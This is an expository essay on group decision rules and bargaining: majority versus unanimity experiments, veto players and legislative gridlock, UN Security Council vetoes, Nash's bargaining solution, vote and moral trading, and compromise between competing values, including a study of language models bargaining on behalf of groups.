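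That reply works only if the losers will accept compensation. Suppose they won't. If each supporter of a change gains one unit and each opponent loses *L* units, a change with *k* supporters out of five increases total welfare when *k* > (5 − *k*)*L*. When gains and losses are equal, the group should require three votes. If an opponent loses twice as much as a supporter gains, it should require four, and if an opponent loses five times as much, it should require all five. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) studies choices between two options where neither has a built-in advantage. It finds that simple majority is often the best rule for everyone before members know which option they will prefer, but that other rules can do better when members' preferences are correlated.

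### Dividing money in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether groups need more time and effort to reach a decision when it must be unanimous. A person with a veto may hold out for more, but may also hesitate to be the one who wrecks the deal. Most of these experiments use a bargaining game that the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a sum of money, and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and the group tries again with a new random proposer.

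Miller and Vanberg recruited 48 Oxford students to bargain in groups of three over how to divide £20. The sum shrank by 10% after each failed round. If a proposal fails, each member can expect a third of the remaining 90% on average, or 30% of the original sum. Under majority rule, a selfish proposer should therefore offer about 30% to one other member, keep 70% and leave the third with nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer must offer 30% to both and can keep 40%. In theory, the first proposal should pass under either rule.

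In fact, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Students rejected offers at the predicted low level 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that a member who refuses an offer under majority rule risks getting nothing next time, while a member with a veto does not.

Groups decided faster under majority rule but divided the money less equally. About half of the first proposals under majority rule were equal three-way splits. As the students gained experience, they learned to leave someone out, and in the last ten periods more than three-quarters of proposals gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each member at least 30%. The extra delay under unanimity cost little by comparison. A failed round destroyed £2, so 17 more failures per hundred proposals cost a group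 an average of about 34 pence per proposal. A steeper penalty could shift the balance. Unlike delay, leaving a member out did not reduce the group's total, because the money went to the other members.

*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), a follow-up with 101 students, compared groups of three and seven and halved the sum after each failure.

| Experiment | Group size | Proposals passed under majority rule | Proposals passed under unanimity |
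|---|---|---|---|
| Sum shrinks by 10% | 3 | 87% | 70% |
| Sum halves | 3 | 88% | 74% |
| Sum halves | 7 | 75% | 67% |

Buchanan and Tullock had expected unanimity's disadvantage relative to majority rule to grow with group size. Proposals failed more often in groups of seven than in groups of three, but the difference in failure rates between the two rules was no larger. Having a veto did not generally make people tougher. In groups of seven, members offered something less than an equal share accepted 75% of the time under unanimity and 51% under majority rule. More proposals failed under unanimity largely because more people had to accept them. Proposers were also greedier in the larger groups. Under majority rule they asked for 1.75 times an equal share on average, compared with 1.21 times in groups of three.

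These results don't contradict Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem that unanimous agreement becomes less likely as a group grows. It applies to people who hide what a change is worth to them, whereas the students all knew how much money they were bargaining over. Unanimity also took longer in Tremewan and Vanberg's *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining* (2018), where people could make and accept offers whenever they liked, so the delay doesn't depend on the game's strict turn-taking.

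### Groups that choose their own threshold

Hoffer and Niederjohn tested whether people choose thresholds as Buchanan and Tullock's theory predicts. Seventeen groups of five played nine rounds each. In every round, the group first decided how many votes, from one to five, the next choice would need. A randomly chosen member then proposed a point on a grid. Each member started with $30 and lost money in proportion to the distance between the chosen point and their own ideal point. This loss represented external costs. The group also paid a fee, representing decision costs, for every vote the proposer collected.

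People responded to both the cost of distance and the cost of votes. The threshold they voted for averaged 2.18 when distance cost little and votes cost $2 each, and 3.66 when distance was expensive and votes cost $0.50. No group adopted a unanimity rule.

Groups with lower thresholds usually earned more in the same round, but this is weak evidence that lower thresholds are better. The groups chose their own rules, so those that chose low thresholds may have differed in other ways, and charging for each vote made strict rules expensive by design. Some of the published earnings also look wrong. Two averages for groups that let one person decide are $318 and $178.50, but five people who start with $30 each cannot end up with more than $150 in total. The change in the thresholds people voted for is the more reliable finding.

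### When it pays to wait

Delay can only do harm in all these experiments, but in many real decisions a group gains by rejecting an early proposal and waiting for a better one. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2020) put 288 students in groups of three and gave each group $24 to divide. After each round without agreement, the game had a 20% chance of ending with nothing for anyone. If it continued, the next budget stayed at $24 in one version. In the other two versions, it was equally likely to be $24 or a larger sum, which was $48 in one and $96 in the other.

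A group that always waits for the $48 budget can expect $32 on average, so it should refuse to divide $24. Under majority rule, though, a selfish proposer may not want to wait. If everyone expects future groups of two to divide whatever budget is available, each member can expect $9.60 on average from waiting. The proposer can buy one vote for that amount and keep $14.40. Together, the two gain by settling early because the third member gets nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to pay both of the others $9.60 and would keep only $4.80, so waiting is better. If the budget can reach $96, even a selfish majority should wait.

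| Possible later budgets | Average from the best strategy | Average under majority rule | Average under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 only | $24.00 | $23.63 | $22.75 |
| $24 or $48 | $32.00 | $26.50 | $26.13 |
| $24 or $96 | $64.00 | $47.13 | $56.25 |

The first two differences between the rules were not statistically significant, but the third was large. When the budget could reach $96, majority groups settled for $24 in 38% of games, compared with 9% for groups that needed unanimity. The unanimity groups more often ended with nothing because they took more risks, but they still earned more on average. When they voted down a $24 proposal, a single member's vote stopped it about three-quarters of the time. Members rarely rejected a $96 budget, so they were not simply being obstinate.

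Unanimity also caused little wasteful delay when the budget was fixed, as 95% of those games ended in agreement. Communication may explain why this result differs from Miller and Vanberg's. Agranov and colleagues let members chat before each proposal, and they cite an earlier experiment in which such talk eliminated most of the delay under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg's students had to bargain in silence, which may account for some of the decision costs in that experiment.

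### What a division of money can show about values

Miller and Vanberg's game cannot measure external costs in Buchanan and Tullock's sense, because although a majority can leave someone with nothing, nobody ends up worse off than if the group had failed to agree. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, built games in which a majority could do harm. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 represented three groups of people, and each copy was instructed to get the best result for its own group. In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played twice under each rule, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and all 15 left some group worse off than before. Only two offers passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone.

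Each of those games included a plan that would have benefited all three groups, but under unanimity the proposers put it to a vote only twice. In later games with the Qwen3-Next-80B model, Ali showed some proposers how many groups would gain from each plan, and agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. The voters approved every such offer, so the obstacle was what the proposers chose to offer. Language models may bargain differently from people, but a human committee that blames its deadlock on whoever voted no could also ask whether anyone had proposed a plan that would benefit everyone.

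Money given out by an experimenter also belongs to nobody in particular, while people in real disputes often believe they deserve a certain outcome. In *Legislative bargaining with joint production*, Merkel and Vanberg (2019) had participants produce the money by completing a task. Suppose Ana contributes half of the total and two others contribute a quarter each. She might claim half, while the others might argue for equal thirds. Under unanimity, every proposal fell between equal shares and shares proportional to contributions. Under majority rule, most still did, and few people tried to leave anyone out. Majorities may therefore treat a minority better than the earlier experiments suggest, at least when everyone recognizes the minority's claim as legitimate.

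But even these participants could compromise between two ideas of fairness, because money can be divided down to the penny. These experiments are useful for understanding budget disputes, where people want more of the same thing and can trade, but much less useful for understanding someone like Ben, who won't bargain over living soil. A higher threshold might get Ana a larger share of the money, but it would let Ben block the car park.

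## Do more divided governments pass fewer reforms?

If vetoes work as Tsebelis describes, governments whose parties want very different things should change fewer laws. *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1999) tested this on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries. The countries adopted 75 significant ones between 1981 and 1991. Governments adopted fewer when their parties were further apart ideologically, and more when they lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors.

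Seventy-five laws is only about one per country every two years. Later studies, several of which Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) describe in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, gave mixed results. An analysis of Irish bills from 1949 to 2000 found only a marginal effect, and a study of 52 international labour conventions found that the distance between veto players did not explain which ones countries ratified. Budgets fit the theory better. Across 19 industrialized countries between 1973 and 1990, budgets changed less when veto players were further apart.

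### Reforms in 13 European countries

Angelova and her co-authors then assembled a much larger record of about 5,600 reform measures in social, labour, economic and tax policy, which 13 West European countries introduced over roughly 20 years from the mid-1980s. Research assistants read more than 1,000 country reports, most of them written for businesses by the Economist Intelligence Unit, and recorded every concrete change separately. For example, they counted a new five-day qualification period for unemployment benefits, but not a vague remark that a government had begun to fight unemployment. The average was 17.7 measures per country per year, with a range from 1 to 52.

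The researchers placed parties on a left-right scale using their election manifestos and measured the gap between the two governing parties furthest apart. They compared different years in the same country, so lasting differences between countries, such as their electoral systems, could not distort the results.

Across all governments, the gap between governing parties had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. But in minimal winning cabinets, which would lose their majority if any governing party left, the predicted number fell from about 21 a year with the smallest gap to 14 with the largest. Part of this difference is between coalitions and single-party governments, which have no gap.

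The distance between cabinet parties describes the obstacle to reform well only when the cabinet has a majority and needs all its parties to keep it. In a parliament with 100 seats, if a party with 35 seats governs with a party that has 20, neither can pass a law without the other, so each has a veto. If a third party with 10 seats joins them, the first two can still pass laws without it, so it has no veto. If a party with 40 seats governs alone, it needs at least 11 votes from the opposition, so some of the vetoes lie outside the cabinet.

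Tsebelis had argued that all governing parties are veto players in practice. A coalition presumably has a reason to keep a party it doesn't need for a majority, and a minority government in the political centre can find partners on either side. But when he analysed his labour laws separately by type of cabinet, the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets. The same pattern in 5,600 measures is less likely to be a coincidence, though the two data sets share some countries and years.

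Angelova and her colleagues also compared the gap with two reasons a government might want change: recession and dislike of existing policy. They estimated that dislike from the distance between a government and those of the previous four years.

| Change in conditions | Estimated change in reform measures per year |
|---|---|
| The economy shrinks over the year | 21% more |
| Distance from previous governments rises from very low to very high | about 25% more |
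| Gap within a minimal winning cabinet rises from very low to very high | about 32% fewer |

In the last two rows, "very low" and "very high" mean the 5th and 95th percentiles. The three effects are similar in size, and they are compatible, because a government can badly want change and still struggle to agree on it. In the earlier tax example, even parties that were far apart could agree to abandon a rate they both disliked. The recession result also fits Alesina and Drazen's prediction that a severe crisis can end a delay that a mild one would not.

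### What predicts gridlock in Congress?

In the United States, "divided government" usually means that the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress. The political scientist David Mayhew found in 1991 that Congress had passed about as many landmark laws under divided government as under one party's control.

A count of laws does not show how many problems were waiting for one, however. Binder (1999), in *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96*, therefore compared what Congress failed to do with what was on its agenda:

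gridlock score = salient issues left unresolved / all salient issues

She built the agenda from unsigned editorials in the *New York Times*. An issue counted as salient if the newspaper published at least four editorials on it during a two-year Congress, whether they favoured or opposed action. She then used news coverage and congressional documents to determine whether Congress and the president had acted on each issue. If they left 12 of 20 salient issues unresolved, the score would be 60%.

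Binder's *Polarized We Govern?* (2014) extended the series to 2012. Scores rose over the decades from a low in the mid-1960s, when Lyndon Johnson was president.

| Congress | Control | Salient issues left unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | Democratic president, Republican Congress | about 71% |
| 2001–02 | Republican president, Senate changed hands | 34% |
| 2003–04 | Republicans controlled everything | 60% |
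| 2009–10 | Democrats controlled everything | just over 40% |
| 2011–12 | Democratic president and Senate, Republican House | 71% |

The score for 2001–02 is low largely because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Eight of that Congress's 35 salient issues arose from the attacks, and it acted on all eight. It left just under half of the other 27 unresolved.

Polarization and disagreement between the House and the Senate both predicted a higher score across the 33 Congresses. Binder measured polarization by the shortage of moderates and the distance between the parties, and disagreement between the chambers by how differently they voted on identical bills. Divided government had a weak effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect became significant when she left out the 2003–04 Congress, so this result is fragile. Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*,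 looked at proposals from 1975 to 1994 and found no effect of divided government after accounting for polarization and the parties' shares of seats.

Krehbiel's theory predicts the weak effect of divided government. One-party control has not prevented deadlock recently either. In 2026, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, most of the Department of Homeland Security reopened only after a 76-day shutdown, according to To Vima's *Why Congress Is Struggling to Do the Bare Minimum*.

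Binder's measure of "gridlock" includes every salient issue that Congress leaves unresolved, even if no available law would have satisfied most of its members. It is therefore broader than a count of blocked majorities or missed Pareto improvements.

### What counts as a reform?

How productive recent Congresses look depends on how laws are counted. Good Authority's *Why Congress's 2023 was so dismal* (2023) counted 30 new laws that year, the fewest since at least 1969. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the full two-year Congress. But University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* quotes the political scientist Craig Volden, who also counted bills that Congress had folded into larger ones. He found that more than 200 bills became law on their own and another 200 as parts of larger packages, which put this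 Congress nearly level with the previous one.

In *Congress as Problem Solver*, Curry and Lee (2026) find that the number of laws Congress passes has fallen since the middle of the twentieth century, but the total number of pages has not. The 2019–20 Congress, under divided government, and the 2021–22 Congress, under Democratic control, both set records for the total volume of legislation. Page counts are also a crude measure, since a short law can change more than a long one.

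Binder's score avoids this problem but requires judgments about what counts as action. She counted a two-year highway law passed in 2012 as a success, although Congress had traditionally passed six-year laws and this one did not solve the long-term funding problem. She therefore thinks her score of 71% understates the deadlock of 2011–12.

Demand for change is even harder to observe. Editors at the *New York Times* may overlook problems that matter to other people, and may not bother to write about a hopeless cause. Unresolved issues also return in later Congresses, which lengthens the agenda. The European researchers had no list of desired reforms, so they inferred demand from recessions and changes of government. Parties also choose their coalition partners. If parties that expect constant deadlock refuse to govern together, the coalitions that do form between parties with distant positions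 will be unusually good at finding agreement, and the data will understate how much distance hinders reform.

### Vetoes at the United Nations

A substantive resolution of the UN Security Council needs votes in favour from nine of its 15 members, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto it. Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) counts 46 resolutions in 2024, the fewest since 1991. The Council adopted 16 in the first half of 2025, compared with 20 in the same months of 2024, and seven of the 16 were not unanimous.

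The United Nations reports fewer decisions in 2025 than in 2024, even though vetoes fell to their lowest level since 2021, so vetoes don't seem to explain the decline. The figures for 2024 fit that explanation better, since vetoes stopped seven drafts that year, more than the year before, according to a speaker in a United Nations transcript.

One possible reason is that countries do not put forward drafts they expect to fail. The count of vetoes does not include drafts that never reached a vote because of a threatened veto. The United Nations reports that Myanmar's delegate complained to the General Assembly of "de facto vetoes" that had paralysed the Council's work on his country.

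The number of resolutions can also mislead, because it can fall without any deadlock. The Council regularly renews the mandates of peacekeeping missions, so it adopts fewer resolutions after it agrees to close a mission. Neither count shows how many conflicts needed action that the Council could not agree on.

### Blocking a change to win the next election

A party may block a proposal it likes to deny its opponents the credit. Binder cites research by Frances Lee showing that House and Senate majorities since 1980 have been about half as large, on average, as those between 1933 and 1980. When control could change at the next election, the minority has more reason to reject half of what it wants now and hope to get all of it later. In Europe, opposition parties may refuse to support a minority government's proposal even if they prefer it to the status quo.

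The link between polarization and gridlock is hard to interpret because researchers usually infer legislators' ideologies from their votes. A party that votes no to embarrass the president will therefore look more ideologically extreme than it is. Binder acknowledges that voting records reflect both ideology and this kind of partisan strategy. Her results support the claim that hostile parties pass fewer laws more strongly than the claim that parties with different values do.

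Measures of the distance between parties can also miss conflict inside them. Four times in 2023, hardline House Republicans joined every Democrat to defeat Republican leaders' rules for debating bills. This obstruction led the leaders to work more with Democrats, whose votes helped pass several major measures under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

### Are fewer laws worse?

Curry and Lee argue that the difficulty of passing laws forces parties to compromise. They followed 312 priorities of majority parties in Congress from 1985 to 2024, of which 152 became law. The majority got its way without significant concessions in only 14% of those 152 cases. In more than half, it dropped contentious parts of its proposal to win votes from the other party.

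They also argue that laws passed by one party alone are easier to reverse. Democrats created tax credits for clean energy in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 without any Republican votes. Three years later, Republicans passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which set out to end or phase out many of the credits after businesses had invested billions of dollars counting on them.

But the laws that pass are a selective sample. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so nearly every one that passes will have broad support, however many others fail. More than half of the 312 priorities did not become law, and we cannot tell from the compromises behind the rest whether those failures were harmless. Binder warns that problems can grow while Congress puts off dealing with them. Delay can do harm even when Congress agrees at the last minute, as in 2011, when a standoff over government borrowing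 led to the first downgrade of the country's credit rating.

### Would voters rather lose than see nothing done?

Flynn and Harbridge (2015), in *How Partisan Conflict in Congress Affects Public Opinion*, tested how Americans judge gridlock. In 2014, they asked 693 people online to read about a debate in Congress on energy and 665 others to read about one on gun ownership. Each participant read a randomly assigned ending, which was a compromise, a win for one party or no law, and then rated how Congress was handling the issue. The table compares party supporters' ratings after the other outcomes with their ratings when their own party won.

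| Outcome | Energy | Gun ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 10 points lower | 4 points lower |
| The other party wins | 23 points lower | 21 points lower |
| Gridlock | 38 points lower | 18 points lower |

On energy, people rated Congress 15 points higher after their own side lost than after gridlock. On guns, they rated it slightly higher after gridlock, but the difference was not statistically significant. Flynn and Harbridge had expected this contrast because both parties want cheaper energy and less dependence on imports, but they disagree about the goal of gun policy. Someone who wants fewer guns gains nothing from a law that expands ownership, but may prefer the other party's energy plan to no plan at all.

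The reason given for the deadlock also affected ratings on energy. They were 6.6 points lower when participants read that the parties had refused to give each other a victory before an election than when they read that the parties had stood by their principles. The reason made no difference on guns.

The participants were not a representative sample, and they rated Congress's performance, which is not quite the same as choosing between defeat and deadlock. They learned only that a law favoured one party's priorities, without the details that might have made defeat feel worse.

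Other evidence suggests that politicians may get less credit for compromise. In an experiment described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014), people rated a compromise budget no better than a victory for the rival party. A legislator whose supporters think that way has little to gain from compromising, even if deadlock would anger those supporters more.

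## Can opposed groups bargain their way to a compromise?

A town owns an empty hall and a derelict riverbank, and it can develop them only if two groups agree. The musicians want to turn the hall into a concert hall and, less urgently, the riverbank into a car park. The hikers want to turn the riverbank into a park and, less urgently, the hall into a climbing gym. Each group values getting its way at 10 on the site it cares about more and at 2 on the other. It gets nothing from a site that stays empty or is developed the other group's way.

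Deadlock gives each group 0. If the groups toss a coin for control of both sites, the winner gets 12 and the loser gets nothing, so each group gets 6 on average. Splitting each site in half would also give each group 6, if half a site is worth half as much. But if the musicians take the hall and the hikers take the riverbank, each group gets 10.

This deal is possible because the groups have different priorities. If both cared mainly about the riverbank, their gains could not total more than 12, and no deal would give both more than the coin toss does. Groups with similar priorities can have less to gain from negotiating than groups that seem further apart.

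### Nash's solution

The even trade isn't the only deal that beats deadlock. The musicians could demand the hall plus a quarter of the riverbank for parking, and the hikers would still be better off accepting. The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to single out one deal. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be what a deal is worth to the two sides, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what they get if they fail to agree. Among the deals that leave neither side below its fallback, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximizes

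(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

If the fallback is deadlock, the even trade scores 10 × 10 = 100. The musicians' demand scores 10.5 × 7.5, or about 79, and halving both sites scores 36.

Nash derived the formula from four conditions. The sides never choose an option when another would be better for both. Sides in identical positions get the same. Removing an option that the sides would have rejected does not change their choice. The scale on which each side measures its utility makes no difference, so the formula does not require comparing one person's gain with another's. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the first condition can be replaced by the requirement that each side ends up better off than its fallback. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also reached a solution by modelling the negotiation itself.

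The result depends heavily on what happens without a deal.

| If the groups fail to agree | Fallback (musicians, hikers) | Nash's solution (musicians, hikers) | Riverbank that becomes a park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sites stay empty | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | all |
| A coin toss decides both sites | 6, 6 | 10, 10 | all |
| The musicians keep a concert hall they already have, and the riverbank stays empty | 10, 0 | 11, 5 | half |
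| The musicians have an 80% chance of controlling both sites | 9.6, 2.4 | 10.6, 7.2 | 72% |

The musicians get the hall in every case, and they get more of the riverbank the less they need a deal. Anyone who thinks this bargaining advantage is unfair has no reason to think the resulting deal is fair.

Other reasonable conditions lead to other deals. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from a different set of four conditions and also reaches a unique solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the last row of the table, this solution would turn two-thirds of the riverbank into a park instead of 72%.

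An arbitrator may want a compromise that doesn't reward the stronger side, but may not know what either side wants. In *Compromise by "multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) propose a procedure for this situation. One side offers a set of options. The other side either picks one of them or rejects the set and offers another set at least as large, from which the first side must choose.

Suppose one party wants a tax rate of 0%, another wants 10%, and the arbitrator allows any rate between the two. The first party offers a range of rates, and the second either picks a rate from it or counters with a range just as wide, from which the first must pick. If the first offers 0% to 3%, the second will counter with 7% to 10%, and the first will have to settle for 7%. If the first offers 0% to 5%, the second can do no better than 5%, because the first would also pick 5% from a counter-offer of 5%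 to 10%. The first party therefore gets a lower rate by offering the wider range, and the two settle at the midpoint.

Echenique and Núñez prove that two parties who think ahead will always reach a particular compromise. Each party's score for a policy is the share of all possible policies that it likes no better than that one, and the compromise is the policy whose lower score is highest. The drawback is that the compromise depends on which policies are allowed. If the arbitrator allowed rates up to 20%, which neither party wants, the compromise would rise from 5% to about 6.7%. A party that benefits from deadlock also has good reason to reject the procedure, because the procedure always ends in a decision.

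### Which compromise do people think is best?

Nash's formula multiplies the sides' gains, while Harsanyi's theorem supports adding them up. Moore, Choi and Levine tested which approach better matches people's judgments in *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024). They asked American adults to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and to choose the "best compromise". One scenario included these two proposals for reducing the cost of a medical visit, and a third that did worse by both rules.

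| Saving for each of the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The researchers used 18 scenarios in which the rules gave different results. Each came in four versions, about costs, waiting times, travel times or years of life. Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw charts. Each condition produced 216 responses.

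| | Numbers only | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the proposal with the highest product | 54% | 67% to 76% |
| Chose the proposal with the highest sum | 17% | 11% to 18% |
| Expected from random choice | 33% | 33% |

Three to seven times as many responses favoured the product as the sum. The results with charts are more reliable, because without them only 42% of responses picked the right proposal when both rules agreed on it. More responses favoured the product both with charts that showed sums as areas and with charts that showed products as volumes, though the charts could have influenced people's choices.

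A simple desire for equality doesn't fully explain the preference, because the product also beat a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality, and maximin, which depends only on the worst-off group. But asking for the best "compromise" may have made people less likely to choose lopsided proposals. They were also judging other people's gains, and someone who stood to save $101 might have answered differently.

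The choice of rule matters more often for some decisions than for others. Moore and colleagues found that the rules gave different results in about 15% of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of moral considerations for and against various actions, but in 1% or fewer of cases in two other data sets.

### Trading votes

Legislators trade votes in deals like the one between the musicians and the hikers. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) describes an independent senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in exchange for the one policy she cares about most. Both sides can end up with a set of laws they prefer.

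The town had only two groups, and both had to agree. In a legislature that decides by majority, two members can make a deal that harms a third. Suppose three regions have one vote each. A highway would benefit the North and a dam would benefit the South, but each project would damage the East.

| Outcome | North | South | East | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highway and dam | 8 | 8 | −18 | −2 |
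| Highway only | 10 | −2 | −9 | −1 |

Each project would fail by two votes to one if everyone voted on its merits. If the North and South support each other's projects, both pass, and the three regions together are worse off.

The deal can also break down. If the highway vote comes first, the North can then break its promise and vote against the dam, which raises its gain from 8 to 10. Putting both projects in one bill prevents this, but the East can still propose to remove the dam, and the North gains by agreeing. The South and East would then prefer to cancel the highway too, which returns all three to where they started, and the North and South again have a reason to trade. This is a majority cycle, which the trade helped to create. As with deals under quadratic voting, the partners are more likely to keep their word if they expect to trade again.

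Ordinary voters can trade votes too. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to swap. In 2000, for example, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader in return. This gave Gore a vote where it might matter without reducing Nader's national total. Several sites closed because their operators feared prosecution, though a federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal if no money changed hands. The secret ballot makes it hard to check that a partner has kept the bargain.

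### Trading across moral views

Ord uses the term "moral trade" for trade that is possible only because people's moral views differ. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he would find it easy to give up meat. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

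People with directly opposed views can also trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since their gifts would largely cancel out, they agree to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then values the two campaign gifts together at $500 for their own side, so giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

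Before the 2012 election, a website called Repledge planned to cancel out donations to Republicans and Democrats in this way and send the money to charity. It closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved legal questions. The Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on whether to give Repledge the advice it requested.

Trust is the main practical obstacle, since Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. Ord suggests regular checks, or a deposit that anyone who breaks the deal would lose. Finding out what people would have done without the deal is harder than checking that they keep it. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria gains nothing from the trade, and even Paul may not know whether he would have. A contract can't settle that question, so moral trades work best over short periods and between people who trust what the other says about their plans.

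A market for moral trades could also encourage bad behaviour, because someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord replies that people would stop offering to pay if they believed the offers did more harm than good. But each buyer might see a benefit from their own trade and miss its small effect on everyone else's incentives. As with the highway and the dam, a trade can make the world worse by the standards of people who had no part in it. Ord expects the benefits to outweigh such harms if people of all moral views take part.

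### Fighting for everything or settling for part

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) considers groups that could fight until one controls everything. Deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, while animal welfarists want to reduce wild animals' suffering, even if that means eliminating habitats. Tomasik imagines them racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner shape the future. If winning is worth 100 to each, losing is worth 0 and their chances are equal, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

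They might do better with a deal that eliminates 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If each side values the deal at 60% of a victory, both get 60 for certain instead of an average of 50.

The stronger side gets more from a compromise. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, they will refuse anything worth less than 80. For one plausible range of deals, Tomasik calculates that Nash's solution gives them about 88 and the welfarists about 34, so both gain. Tomasik sees no way around this inequality and notes that it conflicts with the democratic idea that everyone deserves an equal say. A weak movement that expects to grow may do better by refusing to settle early.

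Some groups would rather fight than compromise. If both sides are overconfident and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, both will reject the deal that gives them 60. A group may also value having everything more than twice as much as having half. For example, if doubling its territory makes it four times as valuable, half the territory is worth only a quarter of the whole, so a 50% chance of the whole is better. Even if a deal among several groups would benefit all of them, some may break away to make a better one among themselves, as the North could with the East.

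### When values compete for the same resources

Tomasik's groups keep their values and bargain over outcomes, but they might not need to bargain if reflection and better information led them to agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the same moral view, even with superintelligent advisers. People agree today that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any goal. As people become better able to pursue their ultimate goals directly, that agreement may break down. For instance, a life designed for maximum pleasure could look very different from one designed to satisfy a person's desires.

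They put more hope in partial convergence followed by trade. A minority might arrive at the correct moral view, if there is one, and bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a small group wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Arguments like this helped persuade MacAskill to raise his estimate of how good the future will be, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of its potential value to between 5% and 10%.

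Such deals are hardest between groups that want the same resources for different purposes. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie has more in common with Bob, but she probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, because no act of worship can honour both gods. Sometimes one project can serve two values. For example, people who value pleasure and people who value wisdom could build a society that is both happy and wise. But when each side always wants more resources and has strict requirements for how to use them, a shared project may satisfy neither side much better than dividing the resources would.

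*Stratified Utopia*, an essay that builds on the same idea, proposes to divide the universe according to which resources matter most under each set of values. The region around Earth would be used for everyday values, such as raising children and being admired by friends. The distant galaxies would be used for values without a natural limit, such as maximizing total well-being. Suppose each side values its own region at 100 and the other's at 1, and would otherwise get half of both, worth 50.5. Exchanging those halves would give each side all of its own region, worth 100. Both would gain for the same reason that the musicians and hikers gain from their exchange.

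The essay gives something like this only about a 5% chance. One kind of value might dominate before any division, a side might later break the agreement, or people with everyday values might come to want distant resources too. A person who wants to outrank a rival, for example, may not be content with one planet. The essay also suggests that war could produce a similar division, since each side would fight hardest for what it values most. That seems doubtful, because a side that wins outright need not leave the loser anything. The plan also offers little to two faiths that claim the same holy site, or to someone who cannot accept what others do on Earth and does not want distant resources.

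The decision rule can also block these deals. Forethought points out that a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly, without asking what the minority would give to keep it. If only a few people hold power, many moral views may have nobody to bargain for them.

### Threats

Since Nash's solution depends on each side's fallback, a group can gain by making the other's fallback worse. Suppose the musicians could poison the riverbank without losing anything themselves, and the hikers would value that outcome at −50. If the hikers believe the threat, Nash's solution gives them only half the riverbank, although the musicians never carry out the threat. A milder threat, which the hikers valued anywhere from 0 to −40, would change nothing here, because the hikers care so much more about the riverbank than the musicians do that the musicians would gain little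 by taking it from them.

Threats can exploit people's moral concerns. Forethought describes a case in which Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would use for purposes he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never been involved. A trade, by contrast, leaves both sides better off by their own standards.

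If people carry out even a small share of their threats, the damage could outweigh much of what trade achieves, especially on moral views that give more weight to harm than to benefit. People with moral scruples may also be less willing to make threats and so lose resources to those who do. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts far easier to enforce, which would solve the problem of broken promises, but the same technology could also make threats believable. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that preventing threats deserves serious effort even if it requires sacrifices, but they are unsure whether opposing groups would all accept laws against threats.

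### Values that people refuse to sell

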